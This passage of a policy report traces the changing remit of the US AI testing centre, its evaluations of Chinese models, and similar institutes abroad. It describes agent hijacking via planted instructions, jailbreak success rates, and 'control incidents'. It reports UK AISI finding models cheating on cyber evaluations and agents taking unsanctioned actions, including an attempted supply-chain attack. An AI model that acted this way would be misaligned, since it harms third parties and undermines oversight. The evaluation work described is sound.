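An AI agent asked to change a customer's flight has to connect to the airline's system, show that it is acting for the customer, and understand the reply. If every company invents its own way of doing this, each new connection needs custom work, and customers may find it hard to switch agents. Shared technical standards would let products from different companies work together.

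The US centre announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. NIST said the initiative aims for agents that people adopt with confidence, that act securely on behalf of their users, and that can interoperate. The centre also asked for information about agent security, received about 400 submissions, and held a workshop on how to classify the tools that agents use.

Agreeing on a message format takes more negotiation than evaluation, but the security aim depends much more on TEVV. The centre studies "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. It built a simulated office with thousands of realistic files, planted malicious instructions in the data, and observed whether agents followed them. It also built a system that generates attacks, keeps the most successful ones, varies them and tries again.

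NIST concluded from this work that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. A future standard that relied on a fixed list of attacks would therefore be vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

### Helping agencies buy AI, and companies adopt it

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and compare generative AI tools. The US centre signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA in 2026 to help with evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* lists the centre's contributions as frameworks for measuring tools in real working conditions, methods for evaluating how people use them, guidelines for assessing them before deployment, and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

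This is a practical use of TEVV. An agency, like the hospital with its triage model, needs to test a tool on its own cases, and the centre supplies methods for this.

NIST is trying to encourage AI adoption outside government too. It is designing pilot projects to raise productivity in manufacturing and cybersecurity. NIST and the White House science office also organised virtual roundtables on what prevents adoption in healthcare, finance and education. Measuring whether a tool makes workers more productive can be TEVV, but promoting the tool is a different job. The two could conflict, because a careful evaluation will sometimes show that an organisation should not adopt a system.

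### Evaluating Chinese models

The Action Plan also directed the US centre, then called CAISI, to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, including whether their answers match Chinese Communist Party talking points. The centre has published a series of these evaluations, including one done jointly with UK AISI.

| Published | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
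| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the US frontier, but cheap for its ability |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Overall ability similar to a US model from December 2025 |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Well below the best US models at cyberattacks |
| September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | The most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks |

For the 2025 report, the centre used 19 benchmarks to compare the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the performance gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One US model also cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance.

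In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the US models. Agents using this model were also 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow a hijacker's instructions. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a rise from 1 to 12 percent has very different consequences from a rise from 8 to 96 percent.

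Other findings went beyond technical performance. The centre reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, which is market information. It also found that the models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did. According to iHLS, a security news site, this test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. Choosing to look for one government's narratives was a political decision, although counting the answers was measurement.

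Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further and said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests don't support such a broad claim, because the centre had tested models from only one Chinese company. The danger also depends on how a model is used. A jailbreak result matters much more for a public chatbot than for a program that sorts a company's invoices and can't send anything to anyone.

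### How the centre measures a lag in months

The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro was narrower and covered only capability and cost. CAISI (2026) compared the model mainly with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks in five areas. It combined the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that is closely related to the mixed models in AI 800-3.

As in those models, the probability that an AI model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The centre reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

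On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). So if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. To express the gap in months, the centre looked for when the best US models had V4 Pro's level of ability. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

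DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as US models only two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 90% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Translating programs between programming languages | 44% | 78% |
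| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity puzzles | 32% | 71% |

The models look similar on science and mathematics benchmarks, where scores are close to the maximum, but far apart on the others. The eight-month figure is therefore a kind of average, in which the centre gave all five areas equal weight. Someone who cares only about mathematics would reach a different conclusion.

An agency instructed to promote American AI could pick benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI states that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. This is a reasonable answer, but readers have to take CAISI's word for it, and any set of benchmarks reflects a view about which abilities matter. PortBench is also private, which prevents developers from training on its tasks but keeps outsiders from checking them.

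Other details make deliberate bias less likely. The centre reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also published a result that favoured DeepSeek. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only US model that met the centre's conditions for similar performance and price, so the finding doesn't extend to other US models.

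### Capability, safeguards and the GLM-5.2 report

Two months later, the centre estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its ability at cyberattacks similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. In its own tests, UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

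Part of China's apparent two-month gain on the United States may come from a change of benchmarks. The results table for GLM-5.2 has no score for ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weak points, and includes a new cyber benchmark, ExploitBench. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored slightly below V4 Pro, within the margin of error.

The report also covers safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of the centre's 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than US models did.

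GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than DeepSeek's models had. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against it. It resisted the centre's automated attack system for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed US models. A report designed only to discredit Chinese models would probably have omitted these results.

For the capability tests, the centre used versions of the US models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. This is the right way to compare abilities, but it understates the difference in what an ordinary attacker can get from the models, because the public versions of the US models have the safeguards on, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals. An open-weight model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a more capable closed model.

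The centre included information that has little to do with testing, such as Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million and the roughly tenfold rise in its market value after its shares began trading in January 2026. These figures are useful for tracking a competitor. But the reports on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro contain no test of political narratives, and their conclusions stay much closer to the evidence than Lutnick's statement did.

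### Cyberattacks, and one model with several scores

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a more realistic test, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models.

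Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended companies.

Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed the release of its weights by two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The US centre published its assessment on 17 September. Other groups also found the model highly capable. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread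 of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so have a commercial interest in the comparison.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3, but its first result was badly wrong. It used ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how powerful an attack it builds. GLM-5.3 first averaged only 0.61 points, far below its predecessor, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

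The institute examined the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything to the grading tool. It changed three settings, mainly so that the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and reran the test. The average rose to 8.34 points. Because the institute changed all three together, it couldn't tell which had mattered.

This table converts the published ExploitBench scores to percentages of the maximum:

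| Evaluator and set-up | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, July 2026 | 21.4% | – |
| UK AISI and US centre, July 2026 | 24% | – |
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| Z.ai | – | about 54% |
| US centre, September 2026 | – | about 61% |

The US centre's score for GLM-5.3 is higher than the Japanese institute's partly because the centre took the best of three attempts at each task, while the institute usually allowed one. A model with a 30 percent chance of success on a single attempt has about a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. The best of three is a reasonable measure of the threat from a patient attacker, but it is not directly comparable with a single-attempt score.

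Apart from the faulty first run, the results consistently show that GLM-5.3 is far better than GLM-5.2 at this kind of attack. They don't show that it can break into an ordinary browser, because the test leaves out Chrome's other protections. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen solutions to some of them in training.

The Japanese institute used its results to propose how companies could decide which software flaws to fix first. Security teams already rank flaws by severity and by whether attackers are exploiting them. The institute suggests also considering whether a freely available model has built a working attack. A team would confirm from the test records which flaw the model exploited, then check whether the company uses the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether staff have installed the fix. The institute warns against postponing a repair just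 because a model failed the test, since an attacker may get better results with other tools. It has not yet tested whether its method leads to better decisions.

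## How has the remit of the US centre changed?

The US centre has had three names since late 2023, and under each it has tested advanced models by agreement with their developers. But its political leaders have changed the purpose of the testing. In June 2026 the president also gave one of the most sensitive decisions, which models count as dangerously good at hacking, to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

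| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Congress gives NIST its AI tasks |
| October–November 2023 | Executive Order 14110; the Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan assigns new tasks |
| May 2026 | NIST relaunches the institute's consortium |
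| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 |
| September–October 2026 | Executive Order 14434; CAISI becomes CAISSI |

### What Congress told NIST to do

Congress set NIST's AI tasks in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act. The NIST provisions, now 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, require NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI, including standards "to test for bias in artificial intelligence training data and applications". The Act also gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework, which became the AI RMF.

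These provisions give the tasks to NIST as a whole and don't set up a separate testing centre. One commerce secretary could therefore create the centre, and a later one could rename and redirect it, without going back to Congress, but neither could cancel what Congress had already required. When the White House called in 2025 for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, NIST still had a legal duty to support standards for bias testing.

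### The AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. NIST's assignments were in sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11, according to *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, in which the think tank IAPS advised NIST on how to carry them out.

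Section 4.1 contained most of the testing work. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing safe and secure systems, including procedures for red teaming. It also had to start producing "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", with a focus on harmful ones, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The same section also required the generative AI profile of the AI RMF. Section 4.5 covered identifying AI-generated content, and section 11 covered international standards.

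Two days after the order, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would be part of NIST. The institute would facilitate "standards for safety, security, and testing of AI models", develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks.

One part of the order required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their red teaming. Until officials set a better threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could estimate in advance whether a model would exceed the threshold, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7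 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

The institute's own testing was voluntary and depended on agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a joint test with UK AISI before a model's release and a January 2025 second draft of guidelines on misuse risk, but no final version of the guidelines.

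### CAISI and the commerce secretary's statement

Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended the reporting requirement but did not close the institute. Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025), then made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days.

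In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his statement, he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

The statement was wrong about the institute's legal powers. It is hard to see which of its standards could have limited anyone, because its guidelines were voluntary and Trump had rescinded the compulsory reporting more than four months earlier. A company might still have felt some pressure to follow a government guideline, for example because customers or courts could treat it as good practice.

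The new remit made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The centre kept the voluntary agreements and the work on guidelines. Its evaluations for national security were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. It also gained tasks that the 2023 announcement hadn't included:

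- comparing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and assessing how widely people adopt foreign ones;
- looking for backdoors (hidden ways of controlling a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and helping to secure American dominance of international standards.

By March 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards promotion. In a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST gave CAISI five focus areas. The first was to "support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". The others were to make the international environment friendlier to American AI, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries. Evaluation is not a focus area itself. On this list it is a means to commercial and strategic ends, and the centre needs it for at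 least two of the five areas, tracking competition and supporting secure deployment.

### The AI Action Plan's taskings

Besides the revision of the AI RMF, the work on data centre security and the evaluations of Chinese models, the July 2025 plan contained several tasks for NIST and the centre:

| Task in the plan | What followed |
|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers | New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 |
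| Publish guidance to help federal agencies run their own evaluations | Guidelines on benchmarks, and the agreement with GSA to support procurement |
| Convene a consortium to develop new measurement science | The relaunched NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 |
| Include AI in standards and frameworks for responding to incidents | A workshop in May 2026 and two publications that autumn |

The agreements with the three companies cover joint research and testing before and after release. They add to the centre's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

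The plan's incident task took fifteen months to produce its first guidance. The plan assumed that some AI systems would fail, so the government should prepare to limit the damage to critical services. It put NIST, including the centre, in charge of working with the AI and cybersecurity industries on this. Ten months after the plan, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still "sketching the problem space", in the words of its subtitle. One author works at the centre and the other at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of the agency's other AI work. The first set of practices came out in October 2026.

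### The consortium

The consortium began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, set up so that companies, universities and civil society groups could contribute to the institute's guidelines. It had more than 280 members by the end of that year, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Its five working groups closely followed Biden's executive order, covering risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red teaming, and safety and security.

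In May 2026, NIST relaunched the AI Safety Institute Consortium as the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from the name as it had from the centre's a year earlier. NIST says the consortium will focus on innovation and adoption, and that its six task groups will each cover a different aspect of measurement science and evaluation. The subject matter has changed less than the name, because two of the original five groups also worked on ways of testing models. The capability evaluation work that members joined to do in 2024 probably still fits the new structure, but work on synthetic content is a less obvious fit.

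### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computers against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3, which deals with new models, gives the leading role to security agencies.

The order gave three officials 60 days to design a system for assessing models: the treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary acting through NIST's director.

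| Step | Who is in charge | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Gives advice through the commerce secretary |
| Determine what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director | None specified for the final decision |
| Design a voluntary framework for access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Gives advice through the commerce secretary |

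The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials when making the determination. NIST isn't on this list, although the US centre had spent years measuring the same kind of ability. The division has some logic, because the centre's remit covers only unclassified evaluations and the NSA knows more about how real attackers work.

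The order also replaced Biden's threshold, which was based on the computation used in training, with a classified test of hacking ability. Training computation is easy to calculate but only loosely related to danger. A small model that was very good at hacking would have fallen below Biden's threshold, while a huge model trained only to predict the weather could have exceeded it. The new test is closer to what the government is worried about, but developers can't run a classified benchmark themselves, so they have to ask the government whether their models are covered. As with the private PortBench tasks, secrecy makes cheating harder but limits outside scrutiny. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

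The framework was to let developers ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. These partners might include power grid operators or banks, which could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. For example, if a developer plans to give a group of banks access on 1 June and release the model to everyone on 1 July, the government could have it from 2 May at the earliest. The developer could also offer only a week of access and still comply with the order.

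Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This rules out using the order to create a licensing system, but Congress could still create one, and agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer would probably take that suspension into account when deciding whether to cooperate, even though the framework is voluntary.

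The briefing identifies several possible gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money and doesn't specify which organisations should do the technical work of benchmarking. A collection of sensitive details about the most capable models would also be an attractive target for spies.

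The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety (such as making systems act in line with human values) to AI security (such as protecting them from cyberattacks). A related presidential memorandum, issued three days later, also concerned security. It directed the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. NIST was already preparing guidance on this subject.

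### The framework that nobody outside has seen

The framework was due on 1 August 2026, and the administration roughly met that deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. A September CBS News headline described the framework as still "hidden", so the administration had not published it more than a month after finishing it.

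Outsiders therefore know the framework mainly from the order that called for it. The order doesn't reveal how high the NSA set the threshold, how many models are above it, which companies agreed to take part, or what happens if an assessment goes badly. The good reasons for keeping the test questions secret don't apply to most of these points. The government could publish the procedure and the list of participants without helping anyone cheat on the benchmark.

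### "Super intelligence" and the third name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in the executive branch (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies must use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and technical documents keep the old term, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

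The order uses "superintelligence" much more broadly than many researchers, who reserve it for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The order's meaning includes the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans, so the hospital's triage model counts as a super intelligence. The abbreviation SI is a further drawback for NIST because it already stands for the International System of Units in measurement science.

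The legal definition may still change. Trump gave the science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Until Congress acts, the order changes the vocabulary but not which systems federal law covers. Wiley warns that the government's terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. A contractor might have to work out whether a federal request for an "SI risk assessment" means the same thing as the AI risk assessment in an ISO standard.

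By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mission barely changed. The opening sentence NIST now uses for it differs from the older one only in replacing "AI" with "SI". The older sentence is still on a partner's website, in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*.

Trump's second announcement, made on 4 October after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, was the formation of a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). In November the White House told the Associated Press that the president had formally established the force and had commissioned a report on risks from a council of science advisers. The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear how the centre and the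 force will divide the work.

### Leadership and money

Elizabeth Kelly became the centre's first director in February 2024. Leadership has been much less stable recently. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of getting it, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

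Two former officials also told the Associated Press (AP) that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the AP's report cites no written order. If they are right, the centre's formal place in the Commerce Department no longer shows who directs its work. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more influence and funding.

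The appropriation for the 2026 fiscal year provides $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, and up to $10 million for the centre. Both figures are in circulation, but the $10 million is the right one to compare with the budgets of other testing institutes. The centre may receive less than that.

According to the Associated Press, the centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. That would put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. The US institute's initial budget in 2024 was also $10 million, so its funding hasn't grown with its list of tasks. If one technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

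### Did the centre stop publishing?

The same Associated Press report states that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This is hard to square with the dates on several documents:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| July | Reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | The centre, with UK AISI for Kimi K3 |
| August | Draft of the TEVV-Athlon framework | NIST |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | The centre |
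| 16 October | Practices for incidents in training and evaluation | The centre, NSA and CISA |
| 2 November | Report on the incident management workshop | NIST |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on uplift studies | The centre |

Some of these documents don't count against the claim. The TEVV-Athlon draft came from NIST, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) records, and not specifically from the centre. NIST published the workshop report through its cybersecurity programme. The draft on uplift appeared after the Associated Press story, so the reporters couldn't have known about it. But taken literally, the claim was wrong, because the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.3 less than two months before the story and the incident practices about three weeks before it.

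A narrower version may be right. According to the report, members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre released its GLM-5.3 assessment after those questions, but that model, like the others it has recently evaluated, is Chinese and open-weight. The last report in NIST's list on an American model tested before release dates from the time of the AI Safety Institute. The public can therefore read the centre's assessment of how well Z.ai's model can hack, but not what the centre found when it tested unreleased models from the American companies with which it has agreements.

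The publication dates can't show whether the lack of reports is deliberate. The centre may have unpublished reports on American models, or it may share its findings only with the developers and other agencies. The seven weeks between the GLM-5.3 assessment and the Associated Press story are weak evidence of a change in policy, since the centre had previously gone months without publishing a new model report. The absence of reports on unreleased American models is much harder to attribute to chance, because it has lasted since early 2025, through several changes of leadership.

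### What survived, what went and what was new

The table compares the tasks in the institute's 2023 announcement, and in the executive order behind it, with the centre's remit in late 2026.

| Task | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test advanced models, with developers' cooperation | Yes | Yes |
| Write voluntary guidelines for evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Support technical standards | Yes | Yes, with American dominance as an aim |
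| Study cyber and biological risks | Yes | Yes, with chemical weapons added |
| Develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed |
| Compare American and foreign models | No | Yes |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence | No | Yes |
| Oppose foreign regulation of American technology | No | Yes |

The tasks the centre has kept are mostly TEVV, partly because both administrations could use them. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon is useful to a government worried about safety or about foreign enemies. The same staff can also use much the same methods to test American and Chinese models.

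The dropped task, on AI-generated content, concerned public trust in information more than national security. The centre's current list also omits bias testing, though this remains one of NIST's statutory duties. Most of the added tasks serve competition with China or the interests of American companies. The centre has also taken on work that its list doesn't specify, including support for procurement and incident response.

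The incident work returns to some of the old institute's concerns under another name. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so compromises limits that its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An agent that disables its own monitoring to finish a task faster would meet this definition, but one that follows an attacker's hidden instructions would not, because someone instructed it to act.

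The practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity and checking that containment works before restarting an agent. Many researchers would call this work AI safety. The centre now does it jointly with two security agencies and presents it as an extension of cybersecurity.

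## How have other governments set and changed their bodies' remits?

Britain renamed its testing institute in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own, and both gave national security more prominence. Most other governments with such institutes have kept "safety" in the names but given the institutes different jobs.

| Country | Start | Basis | Distinctive work |
|---|---|---|---|
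| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Prime minister's announcement | Tests of frontier models, open-source tools |
| Japan | February 2024 | Government decision | Evaluation guides |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Government designation of a university centre | Methods for testing whole applications |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Government decision, later a statute | Research and evaluation methods |
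| Canada | November 2024 | Government announcement | Research funding |
| Australia | Early 2026 | Government announcement | Evaluation and advice to government |

None of these institutes can make a developer hand over a model.

### The United Kingdom: from Safety to Security

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Parliament passed no law to create it, so ministers can change its remit by announcement, as the commerce secretary did in the United States.

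Sunak wanted the UK's AI Safety Institute to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

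In the same press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and he told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. Some evidence supports this. By May 2024 the institute had tested models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and judging by titles and summaries, none of the earlier posts listed on UK AISI's blog is mainly about bias. The government seems to have dropped a promise to work on bias more than an active programme of such work.

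Critics objected to the loss of the promise. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the technology department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination. This only partly answers the criticism, because helping companies develop fairer systems doesn't give the public an independent test of whether the leading models are biased.

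The letter also extended the remit. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He warned that risks might come from people misusing models and also from the models themselves, which is one of the oldest concerns in AI safety. That concern stayed in the remit after "safety" was removed from the institute's name.

### What the British institute produces

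UK AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. Its budget is about eight times the US centre's and may grow. The government's latest Budget added £500 million for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for public services such as schools and hospitals, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement doesn't give a separate figure for testing.

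AISI publishes results for individual models and combines them in broader surveys, such as its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. The institute also funds outside research. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, announced its first 60 grants. Contributions from new partners had brought the project's total funding to £27 million. An earlier programme offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on risks to society as a whole.

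The institute's open-source software may have a wider influence than any single test. In 2024, the institute released Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models. Evaluators can use it to manage prompts, give a model access to tools, and have another model grade the answers. The institute has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, tools for reading transcripts, and sandboxes, which are closed environments where agents can act without affecting real computers.

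Some of the tools address the statistical problems that NIST covers in AI 800-3. HiBayES, released in May 2025, nine months before NIST's report, fits hierarchical models, a family that includes NIST's mixed models. A newer tool, optstop, keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. If a model has answered one question correctly 20 times out of 20 and another 10 times out of 20, more attempts at the second will usually reduce the uncertainty more, so focusing on it can give a more precise average for the same money.

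The institute has also reported problems with its own tests. In July 2026 it disclosed that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later reported that agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One model had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. The institute tightened its security and published an analysis of the model's behaviour in October. A body that only writes standards doesn't run this risk, so a government that has its institute test dangerous capabilities also needs to decide who oversees the institute.

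### Testing by permission, and the missing bill

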